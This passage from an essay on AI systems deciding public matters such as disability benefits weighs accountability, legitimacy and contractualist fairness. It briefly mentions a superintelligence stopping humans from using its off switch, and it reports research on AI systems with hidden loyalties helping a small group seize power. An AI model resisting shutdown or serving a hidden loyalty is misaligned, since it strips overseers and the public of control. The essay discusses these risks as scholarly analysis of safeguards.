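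It matters who creates the appeal body. Lazar discusses Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. He thinks its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it exists only because the company chose to create it. A benefits tribunal that the software's vendor set up and paid for would have the same weakness, even if humans sat on it.

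To avoid being dominated by a machine, people must be able to overrule it and, if necessary, switch it off. Appeals to a second machine might catch many errors, but not if that machine is a copy of the first. Whoever controls the switch also has power. A minister with sole control of it could turn the system off because it was approving too many claims.

The switch also has to be usable. Suppose that ten years after automating its decisions, the ministry has no caseworkers left who know how to assess a claim. Switching off the software would then stop payments to a million people, so no minister would do it. To keep its power over the machine, the ministry would have to retain enough trained staff to take over, and perhaps have them decide a sample of claims every year. This would not give anyone a right to a human decision. Sparrow would say that no switch is reliable for a superintelligence,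 since the AI could stop us from using it. His remedy is to reconsider whether to research AI at all.

Appeals and a switch do not satisfy role-reversibility, because neither would give the machine anything to lose. But the state could also require the minister, the civil servants and the vendor's staff to use the same system for their own claims, with no private route to a caseworker. It could choose a panel by lot from the people subject to the system, and let the panel examine hard cases and reject proposed thresholds. The machine would still risk nothing when it refused the woman, but the people who chose its rules would know that it could refuse their claims too.

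## Democratic authorisation and accountability

In a democracy, a minister's right to set benefit rules has to come from the people, and living under the rules herself does not give her that right. Political theorists call the granting of this right authorisation. Each official may decide because somebody with authority has allowed it, and this chain of permissions goes back to an election. Accountability means that someone must answer for a decision and can lose office over it. The political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship in which an official has to explain and justify her conduct to a forum, such as a court or parliament, that can question her, pass judgement and impose consequences.

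### The chain behind a refused claim

Suppose the woman whose claim for disability benefit failed lives in England. Voters elected the members of Parliament, Parliament passed an act that created the benefit and made a minister responsible for deciding claims, and the minister belongs to a government that a majority of those members support. The minister can't read every file, so civil servants decide in her name. Since the *Carltona* case of 1943, English courts have generally treated an official's decision as the minister's own. The caseworker's power to refuse the woman's claim therefore comes from the voters, through Parliament and the minister.

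Accountability follows the same links in the opposite direction. The caseworker answers to a manager who can dismiss him, the department to the minister, the minister to Parliament, and members of Parliament to voters. These links are weaker in practice than in theory. Ministers don't resign over one wrong refusal, and hardly anyone decides how to vote based on how the department measures walking distance. The woman can also appeal to a tribunal, which can reverse the decision but cannot dismiss anyone.

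Replacing the caseworker with a language model would barely change the authorisation, because the Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. The members of Parliament who voted for this were probably thinking of programs that add up weekly payments, and they might have objected to a model that judges how ill someone is. If so, the remedy is another vote in Parliament, which could go either way.

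Accountability suffers more, because nobody can dismiss a model in a way that matters to it, and the people around it can all blame one another. The officer who runs it did not choose it, the official who bought it relied on the supplier's tests, and the supplier will say the department wrote the instructions. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites Australia's Robodebt scheme as a warning. The government gradually removed human review of the debt notices, hundreds of thousands of debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

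### Whether the chain must end in a person

Engin and colleagues write about "digital statecraft", by which they mean good governance both of digital systems and through them. They hold that authority must be traceable, with an unbroken chain of authorisation connecting each decision to the people on whose behalf it is made. They accept that engineers can log a system's outputs and audit its performance, but they think accountability needs a person or institution that bears responsibility and that others can punish, remove or overrule. On this view, using a second AI system to review the first doesn't help, because it lengthens the chain without ending it in a person.

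For some decisions, they also require a human to take part in making the decision, not just supervise from a distance. This "non-delegable core" covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. The burglar's prison sentence clearly belongs to it, and they include some welfare decisions too. They do not claim that humans decide better, and they think more reliable systems make the problem worse because people feel less able to overrule them.

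One objection is that the chain already ends in a person, since the minister answers for the model. Engin and colleagues reply that people who write a framework do not author the decisions that the framework could not settle in advance. This fairly describes the woman's case if the statute leaves open whether a day in bed after a 200-metre walk counts against being able to walk "repeatedly". But a caseworker would fill the same gap, and people would still expect the minister to answer for the decision, even if the minister had never considered the question.

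The model and the caseworker both have to fill the gap, but only the caseworker can answer for how he filled it. Engin and colleagues say this has to be so because authorisation is "structurally a human relationship". They cite the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart for this claim but offer little argument of their own. But a department can correct a model that fills gaps badly, much as a manager retrains a caseworker, and the minister can lose her job if the department doesn't. Someone who still objects to the model must think that responsibility has to rest on whoever makes the decision, and not only on somebody further up. That may be true, but it is a claim about responsibility that democracy alone does not establish.

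The traceability argument is stronger against systems whose rules were set by a government that isn't responsible for the service. Engin and colleagues point out that a national government may build a system and use it in a service that a devolved government controls. Scotland has run its own disability benefits for several years. If it adopted software with rules set by the UK government, a claimant refused in Glasgow could trace the decision to the UK Parliament, which no longer controls those benefits. A human caseworker on loan from the UK government and applying its rules would raise the same problem.

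### Decisions that citizens can follow

Power may also slip away from the people while every link is formally in place. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He isn't worried about computers seizing power. His model is David Estlund's argument against rule by experts, who may reach better decisions for reasons that nobody else can follow. Danaher's version has two premises:

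1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both.
3. So this reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. The software puts each item wherever there is room, so a drill may sit beside a novel, and workers need the software to plot a route to anything. They know that the system saves space and time, but no human could keep track of where everything is. Danaher thinks that such general knowledge is not enough when a decision is coercive, and that people must be able to examine the factors that produce it, though not every detail. He also considers the reply that the real rulers are the programmers. He answers that some systems develop beyond their makers' understanding, and that where they don't, rule by programmers is just rule by another kind of expert.

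The word "must" in the first premise is stronger than Danaher's own view allows. He judges procedures partly by their results, and he grants that algorithms could find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and perhaps treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore doubts that we should simply resist algorithms. On that view, we should weigh lost participation against those gains. The loss is smaller where people participated little before, as when a claimant only filled in a form and waited for a letter.

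The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari, on whose work Abiri draws, propose a narrower condition. They argue that an official decision is democratically legitimate only if it serves the ends of the elected lawmaker, rests on reasons that fit those ends, and makes those reasons accessible to the people it affects. They call the last two requirements publicity. The duty to explain then has a democratic purpose, because people can use the reasons to check whether an office is carrying out the law or quietly replacing it. If the woman is told that a scoring system took six points off her claim because she had had no recent hospital treatment, she can look in the statute for any sign that Parliament cared about hospital treatment.

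They argue that machine learning often fails this test. The woman's resemblance to people whose claims failed is not a reason that connects her own facts to the law, and the system may be too opaque for anyone to discover what the resemblance was. But they would judge each system by what it replaces and the institutions around it. A program could pass if it applied the statutory test and showed that it had, while a caseworker working to a secret target would fail.

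### Acting in the public's name

According to *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024), some problems with algorithmic decisions would remain even if engineers solved bias and opacity. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, agree, arguing that an AI algorithm's decision cannot count as one made in the public's name. Their reasons come from their long-running work against privatisation. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they objected that most critics of privatisation only compare how well public and private bodies perform, and overlook how it cuts the link between citizens and decisions.

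Alexander Volokh (2026), in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out Dorfman and Harel's theory in detail before attacking it. (He is not the Volokh who proposed testing machine judges by their opinions.) Dorfman and Harel distinguish an agent who does what he himself thinks the task requires from one who defers to the public's judgement. On their view, the first agent acts only for himself, though he may do excellent work. The second acts in our name, so we have to take some responsibility for what he does.

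Since no instruction covers everything, an official needs some way to know what the public's judgement is. Dorfman and Harel say the official must belong to a community of practice, a body of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and that this practice must stay open to guidance and intervention by politicians. They argue that some goods are impossible without officials of this kind. Their main examples are war and criminal punishment, where they share Taylor's concern that a private firm cannot condemn anyone on the community's behalf.

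Benefits are not on their list, so for the woman's claim they have only a weaker argument, that handing public work to outsiders gradually erodes citizens' sense of shared responsibility. Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) goes further, following Immanuel Kant, who thought that without a state, even well-meaning people wrong one another by imposing their private judgement of what justice requires. A contractor with wide discretion over welfare does the same inside the state, because it settles what the law left open and nobody has made its judgement the public's. On this view, the problem remains even if the contractor is a good one. Volokh notes that Cordelli also rejects Dorfman and Harel's argument about prisons, because it gives no reason to people who think that punishment is for rehabilitation or retribution rather than for sending a message.

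A model would easily defer to politicians in the required sense, since a minister can change software far faster than she can change a civil service. Deferring to the community of practice would be harder. Caseworkers argue over difficult files, complain that the guidance makes no sense, and slowly settle what "repeatedly" means. A model could read the records of those arguments, follow the result, and flag cases that the guidance does not fit. But if it decided every claim, there would soon be no caseworkers left to have the arguments, and the practice it was meant to defer to would no longer exist.

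The public needs decisions to follow its judgement rather than somebody else's. If deferring to the public means setting your own view aside, then something without a view can't defer, but it would be odd if the public needed officials to hold contrary opinions just so that they could suppress them. The problem with language models is that a company gave them their dispositions, so where the statute doesn't settle a question, a model may fall back on what the company thought fair. This objection is close to Cordelli's complaint about contractors, and it applies fully only where the state can neither inspect those dispositions nor change them.

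Alexander Volokh doubts that anyone can defer as Dorfman and Harel require. If a friend tries hard to buy you the present you would have chosen, the choice is still his. A public is harder to please than one friend, because its members want different things. Volokh adds that juries and independent agencies are deliberately closed to politicians, yet few people think this makes a jury's verdict illegitimate. He also imagines a privatiser who reads every criticism and fixes the problem in the next contract. For example, if contractors are not bound by public standards, the state can make those standards a condition of the job.

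These objections damage the general theory, and someone writing procurement rules for AI could use the same approach as the clever privatiser. But those rules can fix only what a contract can specify. A department could demand access to a model's training instructions and the right to change them, but no clause could bring back the caseworkers' arguments.

### Officials who can refuse

Dorfman and Harel want officials to defer, but people also rely on officials to refuse sometimes. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. Even dictators have needed soldiers who would shoot and clerks who would process arrests, and those people could refuse. If AI systems could do the same work and were loyal to one leader or a small group, the leader or group would need far fewer people's cooperation to seize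 or keep power.

The check has worked, though imperfectly. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy each resigned rather than do so, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still helped turn the public against Nixon, who left office ten months later.

Whether an unlawful order is exposed depends on how many people must carry it out, as well as on their courage. Suppose a minister secretly orders 100 caseworkers to refuse claims from towns that voted against her, and each has only a 5% chance of refusing and telling a newspaper. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A hundred copies of one model will tend to react alike, so if that model has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting the order, it stays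 secret about 95% of the time. Real caseworkers are less independent than this example assumes, because they share the same fears and watch what their colleagues do. Their objections may also fail to stop a scheme. Robodebt's frontline staff warned their managers that the debts were wrong, and the scheme carried on for years.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, and that outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. A model that reliably rejected unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than clerks who are too frightened to refuse. But a leader who controlled the training could remove every refusal at once. Refusal is also not always admirable. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, was jailed for contempt after refusing, on grounds of conscience, to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, even though the Supreme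 Court had upheld their right to marry.

This argument is about how many people the state needs, so it does not give the woman a right to have a person decide her own claim. Tyranny would be no more likely if software rejected her claim and a few thousand others, but it would be if software also ran the police, the tax office and the army. It matters far more to have someone who can refuse an order to shoot at protesters than someone who can refuse to calculate benefit arrears, so a state that wanted to keep this safeguard could keep people in the jobs where refusal matters most.

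### Instruments and judges

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr reject the worry that agencies give away their authority when they use machine-learning algorithms. American law limits how Congress may delegate its powers, and courts are particularly suspicious of delegation to private parties, who might serve their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr argue that an algorithm is more like a measuring instrument than a private party, because it has no interests of its own and officials must state precisely what it should optimise. In their view, an agency that uses one keeps its power and still answers for the result.

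The comparison with an instrument works well for a breathalyser, which measures one thing against a limit that Parliament sets. It works fairly well for a tool that predicts fraud, if officials choose what to do about each level of risk. It works badly for a language model that an agency tells to be fair to claimants and careful with public money, because no one has stated precisely what that means. The more a system decides what the goal is, the less it resembles an instrument. The agency may still be accountable in law, but the official who runs the model may have to see its decisions before she can explain what she set it to do.

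Judges are a problem for the view that authority requires removability. American federal judges hold office for life unless Congress removes them by impeachment, which it has done only eight times since 1789. An unpopular ruling doesn't normally put a judge's job at risk, and most people regard that as a strength, since a judge who fears dismissal may fail to protect an unpopular defendant. Engin and colleagues could reply that a judge can still be removed for taking bribes, and that a higher court can overrule her. Both points are true, but a higher court could overrule a machine too, so removability would serve little purpose beyond punishing misconduct.

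A machine judge would be too easy to remove, because a government that lost a case could order an "update" before the next one. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022) expects political control to tighten more gradually. He argues that courts without humans would have less democratic legitimacy, so legislatures would feel free to write narrower rules and leave the machine less discretion. Voters who disliked its rulings would blame the legislature, which would then control it more tightly. Winter calls the outcome highly uncertain, and he sees a benefit in public attention moving from sensational cases to the laws themselves. His argument suggests that a machine court would need protection from the elected government as well as authorisation by it.

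### Who writes the principles

If a company's principles fill gaps in the law, the public could write those principles instead. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, discusses Anthropic's technique of training Claude on a written list of principles, or "constitution". He thinks this helps people see what a system is for, but argues that the system lacks any tie to a particular political community because a private company wrote the list. He proposes that citizens draft the list through public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations, and that every advanced model used in the country must be trained on it.

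In a small trial in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's, then trained a model on the result. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. The trial shows that a model can be trained on principles chosen by ordinary people, but the company still designed the exercise and decided what to do with the model. The list would count as authorised only if an elected legislature held those powers.

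Public authorship would answer part of Cordelli's complaint, because the model would fall back on principles that citizens had chosen. But the model would still determine how those principles applied, such as whether "Treat disabled people with respect" favoured paying the woman or merely writing to her politely. Abiri presents his scheme as a thought experiment and admits that it assumes the technique does what its developers claim. He is also concerned with perceived legitimacy, so he might give too much credit to a popular drafting exercise that had little effect on the model.

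### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised that it would make government tenders completely free of corruption. Diella was already helping people obtain documents as an assistant on the state's public services website. In a video shown to parliament a week later, it appeared as a woman in traditional dress and delivered a speech arguing that the constitution refers to institutions serving the people, not to flesh and blood.

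Diella was not legally a minister, because Albania's constitution opens that office only to people who could sit in parliament. The president's decree instead made Rama responsible for creating the "virtual minister" and making it work. Authority therefore passed from voters to parliament to Rama, who had to answer for any bad contract Diella awarded. The title made this harder to see, and a prime minister who says that a machine chose the winner invites people to blame the machine, which they cannot vote out.

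Corruption has long troubled public contracts in Albania and slowed the country's progress towards joining the European Union, so Albanians have good reason to want tenders that nobody can buy. An official who takes bribes also breaks the chain, because he serves whoever pays him. But people control the software, and they can be bribed. In December 2025, the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella were under house arrest while prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged the agency's tenders.

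Rama had meanwhile announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, one AI assistant for each member of parliament from his Socialist Party. The assistants would record debates and suggest how members should respond. Members who are supposed to question Rama about what Diella does would therefore be taking advice from software his government supplied.

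## Whether affected people could reasonably reject an AI decision-maker

A democratic parliament could authorise benefits software that is accurate overall but usually wrong about one small group of claimants. The group might be too small to win a vote, and its losses would barely show in the software's average error rate. Under contractualism, the moral theory of the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, people in such a group can object on grounds that don't depend on their numbers.

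### How the test works

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that conduct is wrong if it cannot be justified to each person it affects. His test is whether someone affected could reasonably reject a principle, which they can if they have a stronger complaint against it than anyone has against the alternatives. Public justification also depends on what people could accept, but Scanlon's test compares their complaints one person at a time.

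According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, I can't reasonably reject a principle because it burdens me if every alternative would burden somebody else more. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints never add up to a large one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines that we can either save Ann, who has a terminal illness, or spare other people a mild headache. Under Scanlon's test, we should save Ann however many headaches there are, whereas a utilitarian, who adds up benefits, would let her die to prevent enough headaches.

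People can complain about things other than their welfare. If a rule burdens a woman because of her race, she can object to the lack of respect as well as the burden, even though a lottery would have put the same burden on someone else. But complaints must be generic, meaning that anyone in her position would have the same reason to object. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which applies the test to chatbots and social robots, requires a valid reason to be personal, individual and generic.

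### Fifty people with unusual records

Of the 1,000 benefit claims, the human panel gets 150 wrong and the machine 100. Suppose now that every error means refusing someone who qualifies. Fifty of the claimants have unusual records, such as a rare illness or treatment abroad, and the machine was trained on few files like theirs.

| | Human panel | Machine | Panel for the 50, machine for the rest |
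|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unusual claimants | 10 errors (20%) | 30 errors (60%) | 10 errors (20%) |
| 950 other claimants | 140 errors (15%) | 70 errors (7%) | 70 errors (7%) |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 80 |

An unusual claimant faces an extra 40 percentage points of risk under the machine, while any other claimant faces about seven extra points under the panel. Since they all stand to lose the same benefit, the unusual claimant's complaint is more than five times as strong. If the office must choose either the panel or the machine for everyone, the test favours the panel, even though the panel makes 50 more errors.

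This is hard to accept, and it gets harder as the number of ordinary claimants grows. If there were 95,000 of them instead of 950, the machine would prevent 7,000 wrongful refusals among them and cause 20 more among the unusual claimants. Nobody's individual risk would have changed, so the test would still favour the panel. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected to contractualism with a similar case. Everyone will die at 30 unless we act, and we can either give a woman called Blue 40 more years or give Blue and a million other people five more years each. Comparing people one by one favours giving Blue the 40 years, which Parfit thought was clearly wrong. Some contractualists accept such conclusions, while others look for a way to take the number of people into account.

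The office can avoid the dilemma by sending the 50 to the panel and everyone else to the machine. Each claimant gets the decision-maker that is more accurate for people like them, so nobody can complain about accuracy. The better decision argument also supports this arrangement, because splitting the cases this way produces only 80 errors.

The office has to find the 50. Suppose its sorting catches 40 of them and also sends 95 ordinary claimants to the panel by mistake. If the people it sorts wrongly are otherwise typical of their groups, there will be 91 errors in total, still fewer than if the machine decided every case. But the sorting may well miss the people the machine is most likely to misjudge, because their files look ordinary. If the machine wrongly refused all ten people the sorting missed, the total would rise to only 95 errors, but those ten would have a very strong complaint.

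The complaint also doesn't depend on the decision-maker being a machine. If a second program wrongly refused only five of the 50, those 50 people could reasonably reject being sent to the panel. For some rare illnesses, a program may already be the better choice, since a language model may have been trained on text about a disease that the caseworker has never heard of.

### Risks beforehand and results afterwards

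The choice between panel and machine also depends on when we compare the complaints. We can compare complaints *ex ante*, based on the risks people face before the results are known, or *ex post*, based on what actually happens to people.

If nobody yet knows which records are unusual, each of the 1,000 claimants faces a 15% risk from the panel and a 10% risk from the machine, so everyone has reason to prefer the machine. Once the 50 claimants with unusual records learn that their own risk from the machine is 60%, the comparison favours the panel. After the results are in, a woman whom the machine wrongly refused has lost as much as a man whom the panel would have wrongly refused, so neither has the stronger complaint. Scanlon thinks the number of people affected can break such ties, though other philosophers dispute his argument. If he is right, the comparison then favours the machine because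 it makes fewer errors. Splitting the claims between the panel and the machine is the best option at every stage.

The usual argument for judging risks beforehand is that judging them in hindsight, or ex post, would forbid almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. In hindsight, Bob would have been better off if driving had been banned, and his complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Yet a ban on driving seems absurd. Scanlon favoured the ex post view in 1998 but has since moved away from it.

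He credits an argument by the philosopher Johann Frick, which Rüger sets out in order to attack. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine is certain to save them all but paralyses one leg in each child. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of perfect health and a 0.1% chance of death. If Ann were the only child, and life with a paralysed leg were four-fifths as good as life in full health, we would choose the second vaccine for her sake, because its expected value is 9.99 out of 10, compared with 8 for the first. The same is true of every other child. About a thousand will die, but we can truthfully tell each family that we did what was best for their child on the evidence we had.

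Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, which will stop the bullets but crack, disfiguring the hostages. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism tells you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10 and death is worth 0, each hostage's prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at the weak box (9.62 compared with 9.52). On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill somebody to spare the others a minor injury. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

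The same objection applies to the welfare office. The machine is just as bad at judging unusual claimants whether or not anyone has identified them, so on the ex ante view the office could justify using it by never trying to identify them. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance excuses us only when finding out would take more effort than we can reasonably be expected to make. Checking which records have few close matches takes little effort, so ignorance would not excuse the office.

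*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's complaints only for objective risk, not for our ignorance of who will suffer. If a program always gives the same answer to the same file, the 30 unusual claimants it will wrongly refuse have no real chance of success, even though nobody knows who they are, so their complaints would count in full. A human panel's decision might really depend on who picks up the file that morning, in which case complaints against the panel would count for less. Rüger, however, doubts that objective chances of this kind exist.

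*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises a further problem for the ex ante view, arguing that it cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices deserve compensation. If the woman spent a winter without heating because the machine misread her file, it isn't enough to tell her that the machine was worth the risk when the office bought it.

### The same mistake everywhere

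A person can often recover from one bad decision by going elsewhere. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask what happens when many institutions use the same system, or different systems trained on the same data. Writing mainly about hiring and lending, they begin by claiming that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs nobody. On their view, an employer who hires only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but she doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue her own interests efficiently.

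That seems right about many private employers but not about a welfare office. The office isn't pursuing its own interests, and a claimant who meets the legal conditions has a right to the money. Creel and Hellman accept that arbitrariness can matter when other rights are at stake, as in criminal justice, and welfare benefits look like another such case.

Their main argument is about scale. Suppose a woman applies to four institutions, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the chance that all four reject her is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625. If they all use one system that makes the same mistake about her every time, the chance is 1 in 5. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, so an audit that only counts errors would find no difference. But under the shared system, anyone wrongly rejected by one institution is rejected by all four, and so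 has a strong individual complaint.

Shared systems are common. Creel and Hellman cite a 2021 report that more than a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same automated tool, HireVue, to screen applicants. Competing firms that build their own systems may still train them on the same few public datasets and so pick up the same accidental patterns. One medical system that seemed to recognise pneumonia in lung scans had learned to detect the word "PORTABLE", which the portable scanners used in ambulances stamped on their images.

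Humans can also shut a person out of everything, as widespread racial prejudice has done. Creel and Hellman therefore propose adding randomness to the software rather than returning to human decisions. They point out that a problem often has several solutions that are about equally good. One program might find nine of the ten best applicants and miss Juan, while another misses Alice instead. If each employer's system picks a program at random for each decision, Alice and Juan will both get interviews somewhere. A human reviewer would also add a second method, but they think software can do this without one.

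Random selection is less attractive for disability benefit, since two people with identical files could get different decisions. A welfare office could instead send each refusal to a second system built on different data, and have someone investigate when the results differ. This would catch many of the first system's errors about unusual records without leaving anyone's result to chance.

### Evidence that the machine ignores

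Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that officials owe people what they call due consideration, as well as transparency. Due consideration means using a procedure that responds properly to people's moral claims. In their example, a judge who openly decides bail by tossing a coin is transparent but still wrongs the defendant.

Accuracy matters because an innocent person has a claim to go free, but Grant and colleagues argue that accuracy on average is not enough. They imagine a defendant with a long criminal record and therefore a high COMPAS score. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes, that surgeons have removed it, and that he is no longer dangerous. COMPAS does not account for tumours. A judge who ignored the neurologist and followed the score would treat the defendant unfairly, even if the scores were highly accurate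 for defendants in general.

The unusual claimants have the same complaint. They want the office to consider evidence it already has, not to make a perfect decision, which nobody could do. A general test of the system may never reveal the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a program treats everyone called Aloysius as extremely dangerous. The name is so rare that the rule hardly affects the program's accuracy, but any Aloysius who comes before the court has good reason to object.

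This argument is against opaque software, not machines in general. If nobody knows which rules a system has learned, officials can't tell whether it ignores something important or relies on something it shouldn't, such as race. Human minds are opaque too, and Grant and colleagues accept that their argument also counts against human judgement to some extent. Like Cynthia Rudin, they often recommend a simple statistical model that people can inspect, and they cite research suggesting that such models often predict better than human experts.

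This recommendation is in some tension with the brain tumour case, because a simple model considers fewer facts and so is especially likely to leave out the neurologist's evidence. Officials can see what a simple model leaves out, but that helps the defendant only if someone looks at his case and can act on what they find. A language model could read the neurologist's letter, though the office would have to check that the letter affected the result.

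Grant and colleagues also claim that officials must sometimes use their own moral reasoning to decide how to treat people, and may not leave this to a system that lacks that capacity. This requirement could rule out even a machine that considered every piece of evidence. But anyone who treats it as a ground for reasonable rejection has to explain what the claimant loses if a machine considers the same evidence and reaches the same result.

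### Whether wanting a person to decide is a reason

Many people object to machine decisions before they hear anything about error rates. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) found that it seemed unfair to some participants for a system to make an important decision from past data. The study is old, and other participants were more accepting. But even if everyone had agreed, their wishes would not settle what people have *reason* to want, which is the question in Scanlon's test.

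A claimant who says "I want a person to decide" could mean several things. If she means that the machine will misread her record, her reason is generic, since anyone with a similar record could give it, but it no longer applies if the machine improves. If she means that someone should have to answer to her for the decision, her reason is also generic, but it depends on the controversial claim that only a person can be answerable to her. If she simply dislikes computers, that is a personal taste, and the office can give it little weight.

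She might also mean that being judged by a machine is degrading. This complaint resembles the one about race, because it concerns how the rule treats her and not just the burden it puts on her. A rule that burdens people because of their race treats them as inferior, however they feel about it. It is less clear that a machine's decision treats anyone as inferior, unless only some people are judged by machine, as in the case of the evicted tenants.

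Some unusual objections are more than whims. The encyclopedia describes Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path, where debris from a plane kills him. He never wanted the benefits of flying, and it would seem disrespectful to dismiss his considered way of life as an eccentric taste. One answer is that Jeb does benefit from a general freedom to live as one chooses, even when other people's choices put him at a small risk. A claimant whose religion forbids her to submit to a machine's judgement could claim the same freedom, and the office could grant it by letting her see a human officer.

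Having a generic reason to reject an AI decision-maker isn't enough to make the rejection reasonable, because the test then compares that reason with other people's reasons. The wish for a human decision might outweigh an ordinary claimant's extra seven points of risk, especially if the person who wants a human decision also bears the risk. If a future machine turned out to judge unusual records better than humans do, that wish would be much less likely to outweigh an unusual claimant's extra 40 points.

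### A right to choose the decision-maker

Letting each claimant choose between the panel and the machine seems like the obvious solution. Scanlon thinks people have good reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, even though they sometimes choose badly. His example is a city that has to remove hazardous waste. Officials could remove it secretly, which would hurt fewer people but give nobody a chance to protect themselves. Or they could warn everyone, knowing that some curious people would climb over the barriers to look. Contractualists think the officials should give the warning. By the same reasoning, the office shouldn't secretly route claims to whichever decision-maker it thinks best, even if this reduces errors. It should tell claimants which one it recommends and let them choose the other.

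The choice protects people only if they know enough to use it. If a representative group of 100 claimants chooses the panel because they dislike computers, about five of them will have unusual records. The other 45 unusual claimants will stay with the machine, which will wrongly refuse about 27 of them. The office would therefore have to tell people if the machine is often wrong about records like theirs, and admit when it doesn't know whether it is.

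Even an informed choice would not satisfy everyone. In a dispute over a debt or the custody of a child, one side may want a judge and the other a machine, and both cannot get their choice. A burglar who could choose would presumably pick whichever was more lenient, and his victim might object. A right to choose also would not satisfy people who think that citizens should convict one another in person, since they would object even if every defendant preferred the machine.

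Offering the choice also burdens someone, often with a longer wait. Suppose the machine decides at once while the panel decides ten claims a week. If only the 50 unusual claimants choose the panel, the last of them waits five weeks. If 250 ordinary claimants join them, the queue grows to 30 weeks, and if places in it are random, an unusual claimant waits about 15 weeks on average. The 250 also double their own risk of a wrongful refusal, which adds about 18 errors. They may be entitled to take that risk, but the unusual claimants can reasonably object to waiting behind people who could have had a more accurate decision on the day they applied.

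The office could let the 50 go first. The 250 would then wait longer for something they want but do not need. A delay also harms some people more than others. A claimant with savings can wait 30 weeks for an officer, while one who is behind on her rent may have to accept the machine's decision even if it is likely to be wrong. Temporary payments would let her wait too, but the office would have to recover the money from people whose claims failed or write it off.

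Hiring more officers would cost each taxpayer a few pence. Scanlon's test seems to support this, because no taxpayer's complaint about so small a sum could outweigh a sick woman's complaint about waiting 30 weeks. But the same argument applies to every queue for a public service, and shortening them all would soon cost each taxpayer pounds. If the money came from a hospital instead, a patient might have a stronger complaint than the woman. The office therefore can't use the test to decide how many officers to hire until someone has compared the other uses of the money.

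Giving officers the machine's recommendations to approve would be a cheaper way to shorten the queue. But if the officers approved nearly all of them, the unusual claimants would again face roughly the 60% risk they had chosen the panel to avoid.

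## Whether a human signature on a machine's recommendation is enough

An officer who signs a machine's refusal of a disability claim has taken part in the decision, but so have the engineers who built the machine. Huq therefore interprets a right to a human decision as requiring human judgement after the machine has assessed the claimant. He leaves open whether the officer must decide the claim from scratch or only check that the office followed its procedure.

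A human may sign a machine's recommendation at the right moment without in practice judging the case. This formal approval is called a nominal sign-off. Taylor's imaginary Judge Joe, who always follows his sentencing program, gives only nominal sign-offs.

### Taking part and seeming to take part

Engineers say that a human is "in the loop" when a person takes part in a system's individual decisions. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, ask separately whether a person can influence the result in a particular case and whether a person *appears* to. That gives four possibilities:

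| | A person can influence the result | Nobody can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to decide** | Manifest humanity, as in an ordinary trial | Skeuomorphic humanity, as when a clerk may only read out the computer's answer |
| **A machine seems to decide** | Faux automation, as when hidden workers steer a "self-driving" delivery robot | Full automation, as in a lottery draw |

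An official with no discretion can be a skeuomorph, a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone with no shutter. At an American motor vehicle office, for example, a clerk may refuse to register a car because the driver has proof of insurance on a phone instead of on paper. Drivers plead with the clerk because he looks like someone who could make an exception, but he can't. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch, because the clerk's presence calms people without giving them anyone to appeal to.

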